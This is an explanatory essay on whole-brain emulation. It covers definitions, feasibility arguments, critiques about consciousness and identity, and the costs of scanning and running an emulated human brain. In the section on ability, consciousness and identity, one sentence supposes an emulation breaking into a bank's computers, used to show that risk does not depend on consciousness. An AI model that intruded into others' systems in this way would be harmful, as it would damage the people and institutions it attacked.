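# Whole-brain emulation as a route to powerful minds, and the advantages of copying what a mind has learned

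## Brain emulation and the terms needed to discuss it

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic method in *Whole Brain Emulation*: scan the brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. So far there are only a few rough models of the nervous systems of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies. The idea interests people well outside neuroscience because an emulation of a skilled adult would be a human-level mind in software, which people could store, speed up and copy.

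Sandberg and Bostrom find the earliest traces of the idea in a 1929 book by J. D. Bernal and credit a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) examined the economics. He used "upload" to mean the emulation of a particular person, and asked what would follow if uploads arrived before anyone had worked out how to design a human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford, which set aside social and philosophical questions to concentrate on what engineers would have to build. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the same topics with new data. They put the number of people working directly on brain emulation at fewer than 500 worldwide. Artificial intelligence has meanwhile advanced much further than emulation.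 Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, already surpass humans in many cognitive tasks.

### Neurons, connectomes and weights

Brains process information mainly through cells called neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, a mouse brain about 70 million, a fruit fly brain roughly 140,000, and the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* about 300. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) gives the usual simplified account, in which a neuron adds up its electrical input until the total reaches a threshold. It then fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels along the cell's output fibre to junctions called synapses. There the spike pushes the next neuron towards firing (an excitatory connection) or away from it (an inhibitory one).

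Modellers can turn this account into equations at several levels of detail. The common model that needs the least computation is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which treats the whole cell as a single point. Input adds charge, the charge slowly leaks away, and the cell spikes whenever the charge reaches the threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage. Some also include neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond to their ordinary inputs.

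Synapses change with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. The best-known rule for how they change is Hebb's, which Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* gives in its popular form: "Cells that fire together, wire together." The neuroscientist Henry Markram varied the delay between the spikes of two connected neurons to study a version in which the order of firing matters. A brain's plasticity rules are all the rules by which its connections change, including how neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. Learning and lasting memory depend on these rules.

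A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. It can be written as a large table, mostly zeros, in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. A recent connectome from the Janelia research campus and Google covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault stresses that such a table omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, all of which a working model needs. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of a brain in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and chemical changes to proteins. The table records none of these, and it also omits the plasticity rules.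 Current methods obtain the map by slicing dead tissue, so it shows the connections at one moment and gives no direct information on how they would have changed.

Artificial neural networks share some vocabulary with neuroscience but little else. They consist of simple units that pass numbers to one another through links, and each link multiplies the number by an adjustable value called a weight. A language model begins with random weights. During training, it predicts the next word of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real word, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

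*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares reading out a brain's connections and their strengths to knowing the weights of an artificial network. The comparison works up to a point, but engineers also have the program that runs a network's weights, because they wrote it, while someone with a brain scan still has to find out what the parts do. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, calls this the "functionalization problem" and regards it as the main obstacle today, because complete connectomes of the worm and the fly already exist.

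### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a new computer run an old machine's software by reproducing the old processor and memory in code, usually without modelling the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They define a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction, describing an emulation as behaving like the original for the same underlying reasons.

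Sandberg and Bostrom also offer a stricter version. A system has a state x(t) that changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), rule of change F and output rule G. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A giant lookup table that gave all the right outputs would therefore simulate the system but not emulate it.

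The strict version, taken literally, is too strict for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, so no model would track a real brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation may then do something the original did not do but might well have done. As for the phrase "at some suitable level", one premise of the feasibility argument is that there is a level that leaves out most of the chemistry but keeps the behaviour.

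Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can learn the diarist's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none. The diary captures too little of what went on in the diarist's brain to determine that brain's internal state.

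A lifetime's record of a person's experiences and actions would probably contain too little information to build an emulation of their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom, who consider this suggestion, put such a record at less than 2 × 10^14 bits. A human brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among 10^22 possible connections. Specifying which of those connections exist would take around 3 × 10^15 bits if the wiring followed no pattern. Real wiring does follow patterns, which lowers the figure, but the strengths have to be specified too, and much of any life recording describes the world rather than the person. The argument seems sound as a case against reconstructing a particular brain from its outputs, but it does not settle how good an imitation could become, since very different mechanisms can produce the same sentence.

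### The minimal brain emulation

To apply a definition based on "the same internal dynamics", a modeller needs a test. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore introduce the minimal brain emulation, which sets the minimum a model must meet for them to count it as an emulation. The companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists five requirements. The table shows them beside examples that fall short, taken from the grading scale in the full report.

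| Property | Minimum requirement | Falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Approximately all the neurons | One brain area |
| Wiring | An accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Connections drawn from statistical rules |
| Cell types | A diversity of types | One type of neuron throughout |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons | Units with an average firing rate and no spikes |
| Timing | The timescale of spikes | Steps of hundreds of milliseconds |

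"Approximately all" is defined in two ways. The full report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain, while on the website Zanichelli and colleagues require 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Both thresholds are conventions. Under the 90% threshold, a model of a human brain could omit 8.6 billion neurons, more than a hundred times the number in a mouse brain, and still qualify.

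Zanichelli and colleagues state explicitly that a model can meet all five requirements and still be inaccurate. They treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured in experiments that compare the model's predictions with a biological reference. For example, a programmer could wire up every neuron of a fly correctly and include the right variety of cell types, but give all of them the wrong thresholds. The result would qualify as a minimal brain emulation but would not behave like any real fly.

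The website's list is also short, with no mention of plasticity, neuromodulators or a body. Schons's guide requires more of what it calls a biologically faithful emulation: multi-compartment neurons, interacting systems of neuromodulators, the full growth and pruning of connections, and a virtual body for the brain to control. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* also counts plasticity among the components that any viable emulation must include, and adds that no existing model has all of them.

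### Three cases at the boundary

A complete and correct wiring map stored on a disk is not an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom say the same of scans, parts lists and brain databases, though these would be useful. If someone turned the map into a running model with good values for every cell and synapse but no plasticity rules, the result would be a frozen emulation. It could respond to what it sees and hears, and it would keep whatever memories the scanned connections store, but it could not learn.

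A frozen emulation meets the five requirements, but Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success levels is more useful for deciding whether it counts. Their "functional brain emulation" only has to show a good range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as patterns of sleep and waking, and a frozen model might manage that. The next level, the "species generic brain emulation", requires the full range of behaviour and learning capacity, which a frozen model lacks by design. The highest of the three, the "individual brain emulation", also retains most of the memories and skills of the particular brain it was copied from. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses a definition that excludes frozen models, since it requires the program to behave "truly as a human", even over long timescales. The stricter standards are the relevant ones for anyone interested in emulations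 as workers or researchers, because a person who could never learn anything new would be of limited use in most jobs.

A chatbot that imitates a particular person, however well, is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal workings are not based on that person's brain. Behaviour alone will not always reveal the difference. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's higher success levels includes a personalised Turing test, in which outsiders who know the person try to tell the emulation from the original, and a sufficiently well-trained chatbot might pass it too. The word "simulation" is used inconsistently for language models. Schons's guide describes large language models as very successful brain simulations, while the essay says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*,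 from May 2026, Schons says that they are simulators "in a sense". None of these texts suggests that a language model emulates a brain.

The third case is an AI design that borrows from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *Duplicating the Brain* describes electronic hardware that responds to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex, and large systems with up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish has. The individual hardware neurons may be more lifelike than the point neurons in many brain models. But such a machine need not contain the wiring of an actual brain, and without that wiring it is brain-inspired AI. It would have to be trained, as other AI systems are, because it would not have copied any individual's memories and skills.

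### Two separable claims

The case for taking emulation seriously combines two claims. The first is that brains can be emulated, including a human brain with its memories and ability to learn. That is a claim about biology, scanning and computers, and it could be false.

The other claim concerns copying. A human child needs about two decades of upbringing and schooling before it can practise a profession, and parents can pass on what they know only by teaching it. Hanson observed that copies of an upload would need neither raising nor training and could start work at once. If an upload is a competent contract lawyer, each copy is one too from the moment it is created. The same applies to any mind whose learned state a computer can read out and write into another machine, and the weights of a trained AI are already a state of that kind. The claim about copying could therefore be true and important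 even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

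## The argument that a scanned brain could run as a mind

The case that a human brain could run as software rests on four premises:

1. Physical processes in the brain, with some help from the body, produce a person's mental abilities.
2. A computer can calculate those processes.
3. Some level of detail is enough, because whatever happens below it affects behaviour only through quantities that a model at that level already includes.
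4. Researchers can obtain the state of a particular brain at that level, along with the rules by which the state changes.

If all four are true, a programmer who loads the state into a computer and repeatedly applies the rules will have a program that remembers, reasons and learns much as the scanned person did. Sandberg and Bostrom list similar assumptions and add that the calculation must be small enough to run on a computer that someone could build.

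The philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives a shorter version in *The Singularity*. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that emulating it would produce artificial intelligence of at least human level. He concludes that such intelligence will exist before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. By "machine" he means any complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of other bodily organs do.

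Chalmers supports the emulation step partly by pointing to technological progress and partly by appealing to physics. He argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating all of those in a brain would emulate it. The appeal to physics doesn't depend on a coarser level of detail being enough, but it shows only that emulation is possible in principle. Computers may never be able to track every particle in a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that quantum mechanics may rule out a scan that fine. Anyone who thinks emulation is practical therefore needs the longer argument.

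### Brains as computable machines

Some dualists would reject the opening premise because they believe a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to other forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he sees little reason to doubt that engineers could emulate its contribution. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

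Other critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer could reproduce what it does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes, which would allow artificial intelligence but not emulation on an ordinary computer. The better reply to Penrose is that the brain is poorly suited to such processes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum states in the relevant structures last at most 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude shorter than the timescale of normal neural activity. Supporters of quantum theories of mind suggest that some mechanism might protect these states for longer,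 but Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry.

A more common doubt is that brains are analogue and computers are digital. A digital model has to round off every voltage and concentration, and a system that used infinitely precise quantities might compute things that no digital computer can. But the brain is too noisy to use infinite precision. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so a programmer can reduce the error well below the noise. Recordings of the electric fields around neurons show fluctuations on the order of millivolts against background noise of tens of microvolts, which allows roughly a hundred distinguishable levels, or about seven bits. If the noise matters, the programmer can add random numbers to the model.

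### Scale separation

The premise most open to doubt is that some level of detail is enough. It requires the brain to have what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation", which means that its large-scale behavior can be predicted without simulating the smaller scales. A laser has this property. Vast numbers of its atoms interact with an oscillating field, yet a physicist can predict how the main patterns of light grow and decay without following the atoms. A turbulent fluid lacks it, so nobody can predict the fluid's large-scale motion without simulating the small-scale motion too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains also lacked scale separation.

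An emulation might work at any of several levels of detail. A few equations for signal strength might stand in for all the chemistry of a synapse. If they can't, a model could track the concentration of each substance in a small compartment of the cell instead of following single molecules. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants favoured something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also includes ion channels and chemical concentrations. Two thought coarser models might work, and two thought at least the early emulations might have to represent the states or positions of protein complexes.

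More recent authors have not settled the question. Zanichelli and colleagues call it "strictly empirical". *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) also leaves neuroscience to find out whether the brain has a "cognitive layer" that tiny robots could scan without damaging it. Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists do not agree on what would be "good enough".

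Experimenters have influenced sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so a tiny error in one cell of a model could lead an emulation to act differently from the original. Such chaos need not refute scale separation, because by Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard the emulation only has to do what the person might have done. Suppose a diner is torn between two dishes, and a synapse that happens to fail tips the choice towards the fish. An emulation that orders the lamb is not defective, but it would be if it ordered lamb every night for a year when the original rarely touched it.

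This reply only works for influences that act like noise. A hormone that makes someone more irritable shifts their behaviour in a consistent direction, so a model that leaves it out will be wrong on average, not just in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom gave informal estimates for each candidate for inclusion. The table shows some of them.

| Feature | Would an emulation need it? | Difficulty of adding it |
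|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Neuromodulators not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Signals diffusing through the fluid between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Chemistry of the body, including hormones | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Growth of new neurons and connections | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Possible | Minor |
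| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |

Sandberg and Bostrom's label of "minor" for undiscovered neuromodulators looks optimistic. They are presumably judging the task of adding these neuromodulators to a program once neuroscientists understand them, because elsewhere they describe building quantitative models of neuromodulators as a sizeable challenge.

People deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days, so a human emulation that ran for long would need a simulated or robotic body. The spinal cord also learns, and an emulation attached to a generic cord might spend months in something like rehabilitation, with its body practically paralysed. Scanning the original cord would avoid this with little extra work, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons. The blood carries perhaps 2,500 relevant small molecules, whose levels mostly change no faster than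 from second to second. A computer could track these easily compared with the activity of billions of neurons. It would be harder to find out what each substance does to each type of cell.

### Mandelbaum's critique

*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022, *Journal of Philosophy*) concludes that a connectome would probably not be enough to reproduce a mind, because a wiring diagram leaves out the chemicals that affect how a brain works. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring, and testosterone levels help to predict aggression.

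Mandelbaum thinks that this evidence leaves defenders of emulation with two options. They can say that parts smaller than neurons, perhaps far smaller, carry out the functions that make up a mind, in which case the scan must contain much more information and the modellers must know much more. Or they can accept the "biological theory", on which consciousness depends on the brain's particular material, so a computer could not be conscious. An upload without consciousness might also lack desires, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. On many theories, a being without desires cannot have beliefs either. Mandelbaum writes that such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

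Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that people who discuss emulation have nearly always expected to need more than the wiring. The Oxford workshop supports him, since most participants wanted at least the changing states of synapses and many wanted chemical concentrations too. Mandelbaum is right that every additional layer of detail makes the project harder, but the evidence from hormones and drugs does not suggest that an emulation must model single molecules. A drug's effect depends on how much of it reaches which receptors, which a model can represent with concentrations.

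Hanson answers the argument about desires by saying that an emulation, by definition, has the same input-output behaviour as the brain it came from. An employer could therefore train, instruct and reward it like anyone else, without knowing whether its motives were real. A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Mandelbaum also predicts differences in behaviour. He imagines a duplicate with the same connectome that is a "sickly sloth" while the original is full of energy.

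Both sides have a point, because Mandelbaum combines two different worries. If leaving out some chemistry makes the duplicate sluggish, the model is too coarse, and the modellers can tell from the duplicate's behaviour that something is missing. If they add enough chemistry to restore the original's energy and the duplicate still has no feelings, it lacks consciousness but can still work. To show that an accurate emulation would sit idle, Mandelbaum would need to explain why lacking consciousness would change its behaviour even though the model includes every physical cause of that behaviour.

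### Emulation without a theory of intelligence

Much of emulation's appeal comes from the idea that it does not require anyone to understand intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom say that modellers need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, but do not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if synchronised rhythms help the brain bind an object's features into one concept, a correct model of the neurons would produce both the rhythms and the binding, even if its programmers did not know that the rhythms had this role.

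That is plausible, but the programmers still need to know how each type of cell behaves and how experience changes it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that modellers need some functional understanding to recognise which data are relevant and to test the results. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the remaining problem by timescale. Neuroscientists have equations for how signals travel over milliseconds and seconds, and decades of experiments support them. They know much less about how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and days. Because scanning destroys the tissue, nobody can follow the same synapses as they change.

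Small errors in the long-term plasticity rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. According to the post, these cases imply that an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules would probably remain coherent but drift away from the original, much as a person might change after long exposure to a drug. It might also enter states that no biological brain can reach. Freezing the emulation would prevent the drift but also stop it from learning.

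One way to find the plasticity rules is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure their molecular state at set times. Another is to simulate parts of synapses molecule by molecule. Passive recordings from living brains are of limited help because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, they often fit many different settings of a model's parameters. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. But people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their plasticity rules, so most of the work of finding the rules might need doing only once.

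A scan of dead tissue also misses the activity that was under way in the living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to matter little. People have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity, so most of what makes up a person must be stored in lasting structure. An emulation might lack only the memory of the period just before the scan.

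Emulation therefore requires a very thorough theory of brain cells rather than a theory of intelligence. A theory of brain cells is a more conventional scientific goal, and researchers can work on it one cell type at a time, but it is far from complete.

### Ability, consciousness and identity

So far the question has been whether an emulation would have the original's abilities. Whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person are separate questions. *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021) distinguishes all three and argues that realistic simulations of human brains are implausible, that consciousness in such simulations is also implausible, and that the original mind would not survive uploading in any case.

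In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) considers whether consciousness would survive if surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that had exactly the same inputs and outputs. The patient would behave normally throughout and report no change. If the final, wholly artificial system were not conscious, consciousness must have vanished either suddenly or gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or an even smaller part, would have taken the patient from full consciousness to none. If it faded gradually, the patient would at some stage have seen in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain.

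The thought experiment assumes that an artificial part can do everything a neuron does. According to *Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objected to this assumption in 2024. Neurons release and absorb many chemicals and change their own structure, so a chip that handled only spikes would not be equivalent. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* makes the broader point that the more functions neuroscientists discover in brain tissue, the fewer other materials seem likely to be able to perform them all. These objections apply to what an emulation could do as much as to whether it would be conscious. Because gradual replacement assumes that emulation is feasible, it cannot serve as evidence for that claim.

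Defenders of the biological theory have a different kind of evidence. Mandelbaum describes an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If a cue then picks out one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. The philosopher Ned Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, and therefore that consciousness involves more than making information available to the rest of the mind. Even if he is right, much more argument would be needed to show that only biological tissue can be conscious.

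One way to test whether an uploaded person is the same person is to imagine a scan that leaves the original alive. Chalmers calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Gradual replacement, however, suggests that Dave would survive uploading. If surgeons replace one per cent of his brain each month for a hundred months, there is no obvious month in which he dies, and speeding the process up to a few minutes does not seem to matter in principle. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan.

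Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could preserve a person only if minds are abstract objects, like novels, of which every copy is equally genuine. If a mind is more like a painting, even a perfect copy is not the original. Philosophers are divided on the closely related case of a teleporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

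Questions about identity and consciousness don't change what emulations could do. If Dave was a good contract lawyer before a non-destructive scan, there are now two good contract lawyers, whichever of them counts as Dave. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for this reason, and argues that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The risks don't depend on consciousness either, since an emulation that breaks into a bank's computers does the same damage even if it feels nothing. Chalmers adds that, beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate only makes it more like the original, not more intelligent. Going beyond the human level would take faster hardware, large groups of emulations or changes to the emulated brains.

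Whether emulations are conscious still matters for how people ought to treat them, and beliefs about personal identity could affect who agrees to a scan that destroys the brain. But even if almost everyone refused, one skilled volunteer would be enough, because the resulting emulation could be copied any number of times.

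## What it would take to scan and run a human brain

Emulating one volunteer's brain would require a laboratory to map about 86 billion neurons and more than 10^14 synapses, and a data centre to run the resulting model. Known methods could probably do both. With today's equipment, however, the map would cost on the order of $100 billion, and running the emulation would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Both figures also depend on a method for turning the map into a working model, which researchers don't have.

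### From tissue to wiring diagram

Connectome projects follow roughly the same steps whatever the animal. Technicians first fix the brain by filling it with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then remove it and cut it into slabs. In the most established method, they stain the tissue with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, shave it into sections around 30 nanometres thick, and photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images, identifies which parts of each image belong to the same cell, and traces each cell from one section to the next. Finally, human proofreaders look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons into one.

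The images must be sharp enough to show the thinnest axons, the output fibres of neurons, which are only about 50 nanometres wide. Synapses are larger, at 200 to 800 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. If each image covers a 20-nanometre slice, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software loses track of the axon in just one of them, it may attach everything beyond that point to the wrong cell or to none.

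Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images to map the brain of a single fruit fly, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A human brain has about 30 million times the volume.

### Electron and expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can show specific molecules, but they blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians form a water-absorbing gel throughout a piece of brain, loosen the proteins and add water, so that the gel swells and pulls everything apart evenly. A recent version, LICONN, enlarges tissue about 16-fold in each direction, which would turn a human brain into about five cubic metres of gel.

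| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A few nanometres or better | About 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) |
| Speed of one microscope | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second (LICONN) |
| Molecular information | Cell shapes, and at most one or two proteins per section | Several proteins at once, and about 20 with repeated staining |
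| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Microscope-years for a human brain | About 190,000 | About 900,000 |

A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, each 10 nanometres across. The fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, average at most 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime, so one microscope would need at least about 190,000 years to scan the whole brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the resulting cost at around $100 billion.

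Expansion microscopy is slower at present because the LICONN team used an ordinary microscope, which took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A faster design called ExA-SPIM records 56 times as many voxels per second and costs $175,000 to $250,000. The post estimates that combining the two would take 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion. Nobody has built this combination, and it would need better optics. ExA-SPIM resolves about 250 nanometres in tissue expanded fourfold, so 16-fold expansion would bring it only to about 60 nanometres, which is still three times too coarse. The $4 billion excludes the cost of the 1,000 to 2,000 technicians who would spend a year preparing 1.2 million small blocks of tissue.

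The stronger argument for expansion microscopy is that it can show which proteins are present at a synapse. Two synapses with different receptors can look identical under an electron microscope even though they respond differently to the same signal. Researchers using LICONN have stained proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that mark gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. A model needs this kind of information, but each extra round of staining adds time and money.

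Labels could also make tracing easier. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to give each neuron its own random mixture of up to 18 marker proteins, so that software can match pieces of the same neuron across a gap. In tests on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But the viruses have to reach the neurons while the animal is alive, so a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan. One of the better viruses reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood.

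### Why the scan destroys the brain

Every method that can map synapses across a large volume needs dead tissue. The first step, fixation, stops all the chemistry that keeps cells alive. Electron microscopy then requires cutting the tissue into extremely thin sections or removing its surface layer by layer. Expansion microscopy breaks the tissue's internal bonds before stretching it.

Scanning methods that leave the brain intact are far too coarse or too shallow. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, has a resolution of about 100 micrometres at best, thousands of times wider than the voxels needed to map a connectome. Two-photon microscopy, which uses a laser to make neurons glow, can resolve about one micrometre, but brain tissue scatters light so strongly that it works only to a depth of about a millimetre.

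X-rays penetrate much further. Researchers have used them to resolve individual synapses without slicing the sample, but the sample was fixed tissue, only tens of micrometres across, in a special resin that could withstand the radiation. Scanning a human brain at the speed of that experiment would take millions of years. An international project called SYNAPSE plans to X-ray an entire human brain in thick sections at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to map cells and long fibres but not synapses.

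A harmless scan may still be possible, but after a destructive one, a laboratory could not go back for something it had missed. If researchers learned a year later that they should have stained for some receptor, the volunteer's receptors would already be gone. They would therefore want to scan and emulate several mice first.

### The largest samples and the volume of data

The largest densely mapped samples of mouse and human brain each measure about one cubic millimetre. The mouse sample, from the visual cortex, makes up 0.2% of a mouse brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had checked the axons of about 1,700 of those neurons. The human sample, removed from the temporal cortex during epilepsy surgery, contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Its first release included only 104 proofread cells.

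Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample as 0.00007% of a brain in one place and 0.000001% in another. The sample is 1.05 cubic millimetres, and a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the correct figure is about 0.00009%, or slightly less than one part in a million. The first percentage is close, and would be closer for a larger brain. The second is probably the fraction 0.000001 with a percent sign added by mistake.

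That one sample produced 1.4 petabytes of images (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). A whole brain at the same rate would produce 1.6 million petabytes, or 1.6 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at 10-nanometre resolution, compared with about 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. One compression program shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing. That would leave about 20,000 petabytes, several times what a large commercial data centre holds.

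The finished wiring diagram would take up about 2 petabytes, a millionth of the size of the raw images, assuming roughly 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. Most of the effort of mapping a brain therefore goes into extracting the diagram from the images.

### The cost of tracing neurons

Researchers traced the worm connectome of 1986 by hand, at a cost of about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues show the trend heading towards $1 by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, or $86 billion at $1. The $1 figure is an extrapolation, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish larva.

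Proofreading has been the most expensive step. Experts working on the human sample spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors. At that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. Some cells take much longer. Proofreading the nearby branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours.

Software is improving quickly, however. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough, partly because of PATHFINDER, a Google tool that can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours and a human brain 18 billion. Schons's estimate for the mouse looks plausible on these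 numbers, although nobody has tested it on a whole mouse brain. A human brain would need another large improvement, or a process that involves almost no people.

The scan is only part of the cost, because researchers would also have to work out how neurons change over time. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a million experiments on cultured neurons would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. The post leaves open how many experiments would be needed.

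### Computing needs at different levels of detail

The computing power needed to run an emulation depends mainly on how detailed the model is. Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers) per second. The table gives estimates of the FLOP/s needed to emulate a human brain at normal speed.

| What the computer calculates | FLOP/s | Memory | Source |
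|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's tasks, by any method | 10^15 | – | Carlsmith |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 0.05 petabytes | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Spiking neurons without internal structure | 10^18 | 8 petabytes | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Spiking neurons with five compartments each | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 petabytes | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Electrical activity in about 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10^22 | 10 petabytes | Sandberg and Bostrom |
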